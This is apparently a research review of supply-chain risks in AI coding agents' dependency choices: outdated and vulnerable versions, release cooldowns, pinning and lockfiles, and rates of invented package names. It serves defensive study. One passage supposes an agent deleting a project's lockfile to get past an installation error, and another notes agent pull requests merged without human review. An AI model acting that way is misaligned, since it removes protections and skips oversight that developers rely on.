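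The collection may also contain little evidence about Claude Code, one of the leading agents. Soualhi and Suleiman used a later edition of AIDev and found that 19% of the merged pull requests from June and July 2025 had no usable list of changed files. GitHub does not supply the list when a pull request is very large. Almost all the pull requests without a list came from Claude Code, which lost 94.5% of its records for those months. If the edition that Singla and colleagues used has the same gap, their results mostly describe other agents and leave out many of the largest pull requests, which are the most likely to set up a new project and choose its dependencies from scratch.

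Some of the vulnerable versions never entered a project because the pull requests containing them were not merged. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the merge rate was 76.8% for agents' closed pull requests and 82.8% for humans'. Twist and Zhang found that maintainers merged only 57% of the agent pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 73% of all agent pull requests in their sample. Pull requests that add dependencies may be larger or more ambitious in other ways, so the lower rate doesn't show that reviewers spotted bad versions. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests devoted to managing dependencies or to GitHub Actions had consistently high merge rates.

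Agents' pull requests may also get less scrutiny. Among outside contributors who could not merge their own changes, Soualhi and Suleiman found that the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for humans. Between 43% and 56% of the agents' pull requests that mixed application code with deployment files were merged without review from another person, typically in about half an hour. The developer who ran the agent may have read the change before submitting it, but that would not appear in the records. Still, a vulnerable version that an agent adds to a deployment file could well be merged without anyone else reading it.

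All these pull requests are from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The rate may well be lower than 2.46% for current agents, but there is no later measurement of the same kind to confirm this.

For stale versions, the comparison with humans is even weaker, because Sharma and colleagues did not give their tasks to human developers. People do keep old dependencies. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Kula and others in which 81.5% of software systems had outdated ones, and an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) surveyed people who maintain such workflows. Of those who responded, 56.1% said they sometimes encountered outdated actions, and another 26.0% said they encountered them frequently or nearly always.

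These figures describe older projects, where a developer may have chosen the latest release in 2023 and never updated it. The agents' versions were already outdated when they wrote them. The right comparison would be with how often people pick an outdated version for a new project. Many people copy a workflow from an older project or a tutorial, so their rate for GitHub Actions could be high too.

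### Two higher figures

The security company Endor Labs reported much higher rates in *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025). It tested the versions that AI tools recommended for PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet, the .NET registry, and found that 49% had known vulnerabilities and 34% did not exist. Only one in five was safe, which *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*, in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, defines as neither invented nor vulnerable.

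These numbers fit together only if the 49% is a share of all recommendations, including the invented ones. In that case, 17%, or roughly one in five, were safe, and about three quarters of the versions that existed were vulnerable. This is well above the rates Wang and colleagues found in PinTrace, where 33% to 46% of library uses in the inline format had a flawed version, even though every library in the test had at least one recorded flaw. The reason for the difference is unclear because Endor Labs names no models and gives no sample size in its summary. The company also sells tools for checking dependencies.

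Plate and Compagna describe the systems they tested as coding agents, but they report separately that tools made the choices three times as safe, so the 49% and 34% figures seem to describe agents without access to a registry. If tools raised the safe share from one in five to three in five, about 40% of the recommendations were still vulnerable or non-existent. The recent agents in Sharma and colleagues' tasks did much better on PyPI and npm.

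A second figure that could mislead comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), which audited 200 applications that were live on the internet and written almost entirely by Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable. It found "supply chain failures" in 28% of them, but that category covers passwords and keys committed to a public repository as well as bad dependencies, and exposed secrets were a leading cause.

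Deng and colleagues also applied a stricter test than the other studies, which match version numbers against a database. They counted a flaw only if two reviewers agreed that an attacker could exploit it in the live application. Supply chain failures, including the exposed secrets, made up 73 of the 1,186 flaws they confirmed. Mistakes in the applications' own code, such as missing access checks, were far more common. The agents tended to leave updating vulnerable dependencies to users, who often did not know they needed to do it.

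### Why 29%, 2.46% and PinTrace's figures do not conflict

The published rates range from about 2% to over 50%, but they answer different questions.

| Study | What the rate counts | Packages covered | Registry access | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Runs in which the main declaration excludes the latest release | The ten most-downloaded in each of six ecosystems | Yes | 29% (Opus), 39% (DeepSeek) |
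| Singla and colleagues | Added or updated dependencies with a flaw already public | Whatever agents changed in popular repositories | Not recorded | 2.46% |
| Wang and colleagues, inline format | Tasks with at least one flawed version | 267 Python libraries, each with a recorded flaw | None | 36.7% to 55.7% |
| Plate and Compagna | Recommended versions with a known flaw | Packages from four registries | Apparently none | 49% |

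Suppose an agent pins `cryptography==41.0.3`, which has seven catalogued flaws. Sharma and colleagues would count the run as stale whether or not the release had flaws. Singla and colleagues would count the pin as one dependency among 37,574, but only if at least one of the flaws was already public. Wang and colleagues would count the whole task as exposed, whatever other libraries it used.

A 2.46% chance of choosing a known-vulnerable version per dependency can add up to a considerable risk for a new application. If an agent chose 20 dependencies and the risks were independent, the project would have a 39% chance of containing at least one vulnerable version. In practice, bad choices probably cluster in certain projects, which would lower the share of projects affected.

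The choice of packages explains another part of the difference, but not all of it. In PinTrace, 40.5% of GPT-5.4's inline library uses had a flawed version. If agents in real projects chose flawed versions at the same rate for packages with a recorded flaw, and the two studies differed in nothing else, only about 6% of the dependencies in Singla and colleagues' data could be such packages. That is implausibly low, because the Python packages that agents added most often in Twist and Zhang's sample include `requests`, NumPy and pandas, which all have recorded flaws.

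Several other differences probably contribute. PinTrace's inline format required a version for every import. Agents in real pull requests left the version out for a quarter of the dependencies they added, and a dependency without a version cannot be matched to an advisory. PinTrace also counted flaws that became public after a model's training ended. Many of the agents in the pull requests could presumably run an installer or see which versions the project already used, while the models in PinTrace could do neither.

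Python gives the clearest indication of how much tools help. The models in PinTrace, which had no tools, typically wrote versions released well before their training cutoffs. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had tools, declared no stale version in 44 PyPI runs, mostly because they ran `uv add`. The models and tasks differed between the two sets of results, so newer models could account for some of the improvement. But the same two agents declared stale versions in all 60 of their GitHub Actions runs, where they had no command like `uv add`.

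## Is the newest version the safest one?

Attackers sometimes hijack a popular package and publish malware as its next version. Somebody usually notices within hours or days, so registries and security teams increasingly recommend a cooldown, a rule that a new release must be some days old before anyone installs it. Sharma and colleagues, however, argue that coding agents should always take the latest release, because old ones have published flaws.

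The disagreement concerns only releases that are a few days old. A cooldown is no reason to accept the versions that models write from memory, which tend to be months or years old. The best choice is generally a recent release that has been public for several days and has no known flaw. If a newer release fixes a flaw in that version, it is usually worth upgrading immediately.

### The case for always taking the latest release

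Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Cox and others, which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. This is a correlation, and the outdated dependencies may not be the cause, since teams that neglect updates may also neglect other security work.

A simulation by He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, comes closer to isolating the effect of old versions. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, and worked out which dependencies each would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They then repeated this with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version its range allowed. With pins that nobody updated, projects averaged 2.70 known-vulnerable dependencies instead of 2.13, and 8.78 outdated direct dependencies instead of 5.96.

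The simulated pins were often old from the start, because the simulation turned a range such as `^1.2.0` into exactly 1.2.0 even if the project had long been installing 1.5.0. This overstates the downside of pinning for a developer who pins the current release, but it fairly approximates an agent that pins a version from memory.

Sharma and colleagues also object that cooldowns prolong exposure. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, detects a stale version only after a developer has pushed it to the repository, and a cooldown delays the proposed update by several more days. The agent may have been building and running code with the old version all that time.

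### The case for waiting

Most hijacked releases are available only briefly. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of cooldown features, cites William Woodruff's count that eight of ten supply chain attacks had a window of less than a week. The survey concludes that a seven-day wait would have kept most of them from reaching users. The sample is small, but two well-documented hijacks in March 2026 lasted only hours.

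One of them involved LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models from different companies. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, attackers took over the repository of Trivy, a security scanner, and published malicious versions of it. LiteLLM's automated build ran one of these versions, which stole credentials that the attackers later used to publish their own LiteLLM releases. FutureSearch (2026), which discovered the malware, found that version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran whenever any Python program started. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys.

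A FutureSearch developer received this release without asking for LiteLLM. The code editor Cursor had started a tool server, a program that gives an agent extra tools, and the launcher `uvx` downloaded LiteLLM as an unpinned dependency. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* says the attack involved "no prompt injection, no LLM trickery". The developer noticed the attack only because a computer with 48 GB of memory began to stutter.

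PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the hijacked LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installs did not pin a version and so took the newest one. The number of affected machines is unknown, since an automated build may download the same package many times.

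A one-day cooldown would have blocked the release. However, FutureSearch found the malware because it had infected one of its own machines, so if everybody waited a week, some discoveries might come a week later. Automated scanners reduce this problem because they examine new releases without waiting for a victim. A week after the LiteLLM attack, an attacker hijacked axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads, and made it depend on a malicious package. The timeline in Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* shows that Socket's scanner flagged that package within about six minutes, before the first hijacked axios release came out.

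The hijacked axios releases were not removed as soon as they were detected. They remained available for about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* (2026). One of them ran in a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports no evidence of stolen user data or altered software, but the company replaced its signing certificate as a precaution.

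Cooldowns are much less useful against malware that stays hidden for months. An earlier study cited by He and colleagues found that malicious packages took 209 days on average to be reported and removed. Hijacks of popular packages are probably discovered much sooner, because far more people and scanners examine those packages. PyPI says most of the malware it receives arrives as new packages, which have few users at first.

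### One package over a month

Suppose a package has a flaw in version 1.4.0. On day 0, its maintainers disclose the flaw and publish a fix, 1.4.1. On day 20, an attacker publishes a malicious 1.4.2, which the registry withdraws after three hours. On day 22, the maintainers publish a clean 1.4.3. The table shows which version a project without a lockfile would install on a fresh machine each day.

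| Day | Old pin, `==1.4.0` | Open range, `>=1.4.0` | Always latest | Seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1.4.0, vulnerable | 1.4.1 | 1.4.1 | 1.4.0, vulnerable |
| 7 to 19 | 1.4.0, vulnerable | 1.4.1 | 1.4.1 | 1.4.1 |
| 20, for three hours | 1.4.0, vulnerable | 1.4.2, malicious | 1.4.2, malicious | 1.4.1 |
| Rest of 20, and 21 | 1.4.0, vulnerable | 1.4.1 | 1.4.1 | 1.4.1 |
| 22 to 28 | 1.4.0, vulnerable | 1.4.3 | 1.4.3 | 1.4.1 |
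| 29 onwards | 1.4.0, vulnerable | 1.4.3 | 1.4.3 | 1.4.3 |

The open range matches always-latest only because the machine is fresh. An existing installation or an older lockfile could keep the project on 1.4.0.

The length of exposure alone doesn't show which policy is safer. The cooldown has seven days of exposure and always-latest has three hours, but He and colleagues point out that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do serious harm immediately. Withdrawing 1.4.2 also doesn't help a machine that has already run it.

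The danger of those three hours depends on how often the project installs its dependencies. One fresh install at a random time on day 20 has a 1 in 8 chance of fetching the malicious version, but ten such installs at independent times have a 74% chance of fetching it at least once. Agents may increase the number of installs considerably. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites figures from the company Bloom Security of about 70 agent-installed packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Only a few of those installs would be of the hijacked package.

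An exemption for security fixes removes most of the conflict. Dependabot skips its cooldown when it proposes a security update, so in the example it would propose 1.4.1 on day 0. But the exemption relies on a published advisory, so a fix that the maintainers release without one still has to wait.

It may also fail to help an agent that starts a new project. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts its cooldown if the version in the project's lockfile has an advisory, but a new project has no lockfile. With pip and uv, the user can override the cooldown for a single install. If nobody overrides it between days 0 and 6, the agent gets the vulnerable 1.4.0 even though the fix is available. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with vulnerability scanning.

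### How long to wait

Seven days is a common cooldown length, but little evidence supports it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) adopted a cooldown. They usually set one delay for all ordinary updates in an ecosystem, and 64% of these delays were seven days.

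Seven days may be popular partly because of another tool's default setting. Of the 92 adoptions with a known reason, 43 followed a warning from a security checker such as zizmor. *Package managers need to cool down* notes that zizmor by default flags a Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days. GitHub has since made three days the default for Dependabot. Tanaka and colleagues say that their study does not show either period to be optimal. Three days would have been more than enough for LiteLLM and axios.

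### Stale, vulnerable, reachable and compromised

These four properties are easy to confuse, and published error rates cover some of them much better than others. A flaw is reachable if an attacker can trigger it through the application. A release is compromised if someone has deliberately put malicious code in it.

| Property | In the example | Studies that measure it in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
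| Stale | 1.4.0 from day 0 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Known-vulnerable | 1.4.0 from day 0 | Singla and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Plate and Compagna |
| Reachable | Depends on how the application uses 1.4.0 | Deng and colleagues, in part |
| Compromised | 1.4.2 | None of these |

Deng and colleagues only partly cover reachability, because their supply chain category mixes bad dependencies with exposed secrets. None of the studies would detect a newly hijacked release. An agent that chose the hijacked LiteLLM release while it was the latest would have passed the staleness test, and the release would not have appeared in a vulnerability database until someone added an advisory. A low rate of stale or vulnerable versions therefore does not measure how often agents install malware.

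Reachability also matters less for a compromised release. The LiteLLM malware ran when Python started, whether or not the application ever called LiteLLM.

### Pinning, floating and lockfiles

A floating dependency is declared with a version range that accepts new releases automatically. Pinning is at best a partial defence against hijacks, because a project can pin only the dependencies it declares itself. In He and colleagues' sample, the median GitHub repository had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, excluding those needed only for development.

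They estimated how pinning a project's direct dependencies affects its total number of floating dependencies, and found that the benefit shrinks as the project grows and eventually reverses. In their model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of that total (plus one) by −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(size), where size is the number of packages in the whole dependency graph. Pinning therefore leaves a project of 50 packages with about 17% fewer floating dependencies, but one of 2,000 with about 13% more. The effect reverses at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub repositories were at least that large.

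The increase comes from how npm handles conflicts. If two packages require different versions of a third, npm installs both versions, and each can bring in more floating dependencies. Pins make such conflicts more common. Most other package managers must choose a single version, so He and colleagues expect pinning there to have little benefit but not to backfire.

*Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies* (Rahman, Marley and colleagues, 2025) compared the version rules that developers used in npm, PyPI and Cargo packages. Ranges that accept any newer release were the least likely to produce outdated dependencies, but ranges that stop before the next major version, such as `^1.2.0`, were the least likely to produce vulnerable ones. This suggests that, even leaving hijacked releases aside, the rule that keeps a project most current is not necessarily the one that best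 avoids known flaws. It does not prove that major upgrades add flaws, because developers may use the two kinds of range for different packages.

Both studies recommend lockfiles, though He and colleagues do so only for applications, because a package cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it. A lockfile also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies, and the project can still declare version ranges and update on its own schedule. An agent that deletes the lockfile and generates a new one, perhaps to get past an installation error, removes this protection and may update many packages at once.

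For full protection, the lockfile must also record each downloaded file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A version number alone does not identify the contents, because a PyPI release can include several files and maintainers can add more later. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with old versions that many projects have pinned.

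### Why an old tag can still change

The same problem is more serious in GitHub Actions. In `actions/checkout@v4`, `v4` is a tag, which is a label that points to one commit (a saved state of the repository). Anyone with enough control of the repository can move the tag to another commit. A commit hash is calculated from the commit, so it always identifies the same code.

The `v4` tag is therefore three major versions behind, but it can still change, so a workflow that uses it may run different code tomorrow.

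Attackers exploited this weakness in May 2026, when they hijacked every tag of the GitHub Action `actions-cool/issues-helper`, so workflows that used its `v3` tag were vulnerable too. blog.stephane-robert.info (2026) advised pinning a commit hash from before the attack and not copying one from any tag. OpenAI traced its axios incident to a workflow that used a movable tag and set no minimum age for new packages. Help Net Security's *Your dependencies are 278 days out of date* reports that 71% of organisations never pin the hash of any of their GitHub Actions.

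A Dependabot cooldown delays only the proposal to move from `v4` to a newer tag. If someone points `v4` itself at new code, the workflow runs that code without any proposal, so the cooldown offers no protection. Dependabot also measures an action's age from the date of the tagged commit, so a release published yesterday from a 100-day-old commit passes a seven-day cooldown.

When YUL rejects an outdated tag, it suggests the commit hash of the latest release. That hash is current and always points to the same code, but the release could be only minutes old.

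### Unpinned packages in the agent's own setup

Agents also depend on packages that never appear in the project's manifest. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) searched 2,660 public agent setups on GitHub for risky configuration. In 260 of them, the command that starts a tool server named a package without a version, as in `npx -y @scope/server`. That is 9.8% of all the setups and 24.5% of the 1,063 that configured tool servers.

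Such a command can fetch a newly hijacked release as soon as the agent starts, before the user has given it a task, although npm may instead reuse a copy already on the machine. Kapner and colleagues studied the configuration files and did not observe what the agents ran. Their sample also over-represents repositories that advertise or share agent tools, so the rate among private setups could be quite different.

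Pinning the tool server would not always be enough, because a pinned server can still have unpinned dependencies. In the FutureSearch case, LiteLLM was a transitive dependency of the server. The 9.8% therefore leaves out some setups that the same kind of attack could reach. A lockfile for the server would close this gap, as would a machine-wide cooldown, which PyPI recommends because it applies to every pip or uv install.

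## How often do language models invent package names?

In the most recent large test, which gave five models the same programming requests in April 2026, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. People still cite higher figures, some above 20%, but these mostly come from older or smaller models, or from counts that treat correct code as an error.

### How a plausible name arises

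As with version numbers, when a language model writes a package name from memory, it produces likely text that may not match a real package. Mistakes are easy to make because package names are built from reusable parts, such as a framework's name followed by a word for the job, and most of the sensible combinations have never been published. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) points out that registries restrict little beyond the permitted characters and duplicate names, and that naming conventions differ between registries. An invented name can therefore look as normal as a real one.

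Some invented names join parts of real ones. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) gives the example of `react-codeshift`, which combines the names of `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`, two real tools for rewriting code automatically.

Other invented names come from confusing a package with something it contains. Python code that uses the image-processing library OpenCV imports `cv2`, but the package is called `opencv-python`, so `pip install cv2` names a package that does not exist. Models make the same mistake with commands. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that several models told users to install `huggingface-cli`, a command that comes with a package of a different name.

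Models also invent package names by following a real project's naming convention. OpenTelemetry, a software-monitoring project, publishes 170 JavaScript packages whose names begin with `@opentelemetry/`, such as `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Claude Haiku 4.5 imported `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which follows the same pattern but does not exist. This example is from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), the source of the April 2026 figures.

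Simple misspellings explain few of the invented names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% of the names were one or two changes away, while 37.9% needed three to five and 48.6% needed six or more. 張 divides the names by cause into 38% joined names, 13% misspellings and 51% pure inventions. Those shares add up to 102% and probably derive from the three distance bands, which do not show how a name arose.

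Outdated training text explains almost none of the invented names. Of the 76,489 invented Python names in the same study, only 133 (0.17%) belonged to packages that PyPI had once hosted but no longer did. Confusion between languages was more common, since 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

Randomness plays a smaller part in invented package names than one might expect. A model chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Spracklen and colleagues found that high temperatures produced many more invented names. But when they restricted the models to their likelier choices, the rate rose slightly, so an invented name is often the model's most likely answer. They do not identify the underlying cause.

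### The first large measurement

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, and 13 had downloadable weights. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the model Llama 2 turned descriptions of popular packages into programming requests. The models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

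The team collected package names from the install commands in each model's answers. They also asked the same model which packages the code needed and which would help with the original request. They did not take names from import lines, because an import names a module and not necessarily a package. They checked every name against lists of all PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Removing duplicates left 205,474 invented names. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript.

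The 19.7% figure, still widely quoted, mostly reflects open models from that period, many of them small. Spracklen and colleagues call the models "already dated" in their own 2025 summary, *Package Hallucinations*. The rates also reflect the lists of packages a model gives on request more than the install commands it writes unprompted. Only 1,381 of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python package names came from install commands, and 52 of those (3.8%) were invented.

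Their most influential finding is that models often repeat the names they invent, which makes those names much more useful to an attacker. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

The 43% may be too high for ordinary use. In the main experiment, the team set the temperature to 0.7 for writing code but 0.01 for questions about packages. At 0.01, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the repetition test used the same settings, names that came directly from the request would nearly always recur, while names that depended on newly generated code could vary. That would help explain why so many names came back either every time or never.

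Different models seldom invented the same name. Of all the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model.

### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to the five models in the table below and collected one answer per prompt, 199,840 in all. He took package names from install commands and import lines, then looked them up in the live registries in November 2026. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer, so that an invented name still counted as invented if someone registered it later.

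He reports two rates. The mention-level rate is the share of package mentions that name an invented package. The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such mention.

| Model | Share of mentions | Share of answers | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
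| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per answer. Nearly a third of its answers contained no usable code, so they could not include an invented package. Among answers with usable code, its rate would be about 3.1%, between Haiku's 2.4% and Gemini's 3.7%. Churilov classifies the answers without usable code as refusals, but some were probably appropriate, since some Stack Overflow questions do not need code.

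DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in the group with downloadable weights, did about as well as the commercial ones. So at least one leading open model has closed the large gap that Spracklen and colleagues found between open and commercial models. Churilov didn't test small open models.

He concludes that the 2026 models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024 did. The comparison is loose because his names come from imports and install commands, while most of the names in the earlier study came from lists that the models gave on request. The two studies do not establish whether commercial models improved in between.

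#### Python and JavaScript

All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, with a rate per mention 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher. In 2024, the average rate had been higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

The change in method could explain part of this reversal. Python packages are often imported under a different name, and Churilov removed such cases with a table of about 1,157 common import names. Correct imports missing from the table still count as inventions and raise the Python rate. They would explain the whole gap only if they were 47% to 68% of each model's remaining Python inventions. The table removed only 144 to 207 mentions per model, or 10% to 14% of the original counts, so the gap is probably real, though smaller than it looks.

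#### Names that all five models invented

All five models invented 104 names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study, but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Somebody who studied one of these models would therefore learn a good deal about the names the others invent.

Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The models learn from many of the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name or a module name, and they extend the same naming conventions. Slightly more than half of the shared names (54) differ from a registered package's name by a single character, so close matches are more common here than in the 2024 study. However, the registries have grown since then, so any name is now more likely to resemble a registered one.

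Four of the shared npm names, which make up 148 of the 209 mentions of shared npm names, may not be mistakes. They begin with `@ember/`, like `@ember/service`, a module that the web framework Ember provides inside its main package. An Ember application can import it without installing a package by that name. Churilov excluded correct import names only for Python, so if the models merely imported these modules, he counted correct imports as invented package names.

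#### Figures that version 4 replaces

These results come from version 4 of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026. Version 4 replaces three widely repeated figures from earlier versions: a range of 4.62% to 6.10%, 127 names that all five models invented, and 53 of those that an outsider could register. 張's article, written a month before version 4, gives all three of the older figures.

The earlier versions used package lists from 2025 and counted correct imports as inventions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks reduced invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions Churilov removed, 189 came from correct imports, 51 referred to packages published before the model gave its answer, 44 broke the registries' naming rules, and one was a spelling variant of a real package. He could not settle the other 11.

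The figure of 127 shared names was wrong even by the old method, which gives 139 when applied to the stored data. Version 4 does not update the count of 53 registrable names. PyPI's security team had found that outsiders could register 41 of the PyPI names on the old list, but did not say which, so Churilov could not tell how many of the 41 remain among the 104.

### One answer, several rates

Suppose a model answers a request for an image-processing script with code that imports `os`, `cv2`, `numpy`, `requests` and an invented package, written here as `NAME`. It also gives the command `pip install opencv-python numpy requests NAME`. PyPI has no package for `os`, which is part of the standard library that comes with Python. The code has one invented dependency, but the measured rate of invented names depends on how they are counted.

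| Counting rule | Counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every import on PyPI | `os`, `cv2`, `NAME` | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Accept standard-library modules | `cv2`, `NAME` | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Also match import names to their packages | `NAME` | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Use only the install command | `NAME` | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Count answers with an invented name | The whole answer | 1 of 1 (100%) |

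Suppose the model gives two more answers, one that imports only `requests` and one that contains no code. If standard-library modules are accepted and import names are matched, one of six mentions is invented (17%), and one of three answers contains an invented name (33%). Averaging the separate rates for each answer gives 7%.

#### Standard-library modules

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rate of invented packages changes when standard-library modules are counted as inventions. They asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. With the models' ordinary settings, the Python rate was 32.3% with these modules counted and 24.7% without, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the methods they tried for reducing invention,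 the difference reached 9.4 points for Python and 2.5 for Ruby.

They conclude that earlier work overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points, but they measured this on their own models and prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's rate cannot have been overstated by that much, because it was only 3.59% in total. The correction also doesn't lower Churilov's rates, because he checked the names he had counted as invented and found no standard-library modules among them. The correction matters most for small models that list `os` or `json` when asked for packages.

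Djire and colleagues also report both the percentage of all package mentions that were invented and the average of the percentages for each prompt. For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, writing Rust, these were 63.1% and 39.8%. The first is higher because prompts that produced long lists of packages also had a larger share of invented ones, and long lists count for more when all mentions are pooled.

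#### Import names and parsing mistakes

A program that extracts package names from code can easily mistake other text for them. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), Raj and Sahu tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a tool that flags suspicious packages and asks the model to try again. With the first version of the tool, the model still failed the check on 79% of prompts after its retry. The tool had been reading abbreviations such as `np` and ordinary words such as "github" as package names. After Raj and Sahu fixed this, added a table of 24 import names and repaired a software mismatch in the tool, the failure rate fell to 30% on an overlapping set of prompts, so most of the original failures were probably measurement errors.

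A similar problem may explain an unusually high figure for Rust. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22.23% of references to crates, Rust's packages, were invented. The models tested included GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate was 16.18%, more than three times what Churilov found for the same model in Python and JavaScript.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that 45.47% of the names they count as invented crates are real modules, which they regard as incorrectly referenced. But much of this code may be correct, because their method treats the word before a double colon as a crate, and Rust also uses the double colon after the names of data types. For example, `Duration::from_secs` is valid once a program has imported `Duration` from the standard library. In the study, `duration` is the second most frequent name counted as an invented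 crate.

Five others in the top ten, `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`, are lower-case names of Rust types, such as `RefCell` and `u32`, with an extra `t` in front. The `t` probably comes from `\t`, the code for a tab character. The study also finds that a third of the remaining invented names lack a hyphen that the nearest real crate has, but its examples, such as `httpresponse` and `servicebuilder`, look like type names too. The 22.23% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often models invent Rust packages.

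#### Names that change status

The number of names counted as invented depends on when the registry is checked. An old package list makes newer packages look invented, and a late check makes an invented name look real if somebody has since registered it. The first error was more common in Churilov's data. The old lists missed 161 packages that already existed when the models named them, whereas 25 invented names became real packages after the models wrote them.

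A model can also suggest a real package that is wrong for the task, like `sklearn` in the earlier example. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The `tabula` package on PyPI formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The user needs `tabula-py`. Rates based on whether a package exists don't include this mistake.

### What these rates leave out

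The type of request has a large effect. Churilov's five models invented 2.3% to 3.1% of the package names they mentioned when answering Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% when answering requests written by Llama 2. Llama 2 based each request on the description of one particular package. One asks for code that uses "the Core component of the Microsoft Graph Python SDK", which identifies a package without giving its name in the registry, so the model has to guess. Most everyday requests leave more freedom to choose a familiar package, so the Stack Overflow figures may be closer to the rates for ordinary programming questions. Half of the prompts came from each source, and a different mix would have changed the overall rates.

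Both studies also found that models invented more package names when prompts were about topics and packages popular in 2023 than when they were about older ones. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this partly to their models' training cutoffs, but Churilov found the same difference in much newer models, which were presumably trained on plenty of text from 2023. A more likely reason is that the newer packages are more obscure, and models guess more when a package's name appeared only a few times in their training data.

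The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the 2026 models may have seen them in training, which could lower their rates of invented names. Churilov also collected only one answer per prompt, so his study has no result to compare with the 43% repetition figure. None of these studies measures how often a current model repeats an invented name for the same request.

The main limitation of both studies is that the models answered single prompts without tools. They could not search the registry, run an install command or see an error message, but a coding agent can do all three. The rates of 3.6% to 5.0% therefore measure how often models write an invented package name from memory, not how often agents leave one in a project.

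## Do agents that can look packages up still use wrong names?

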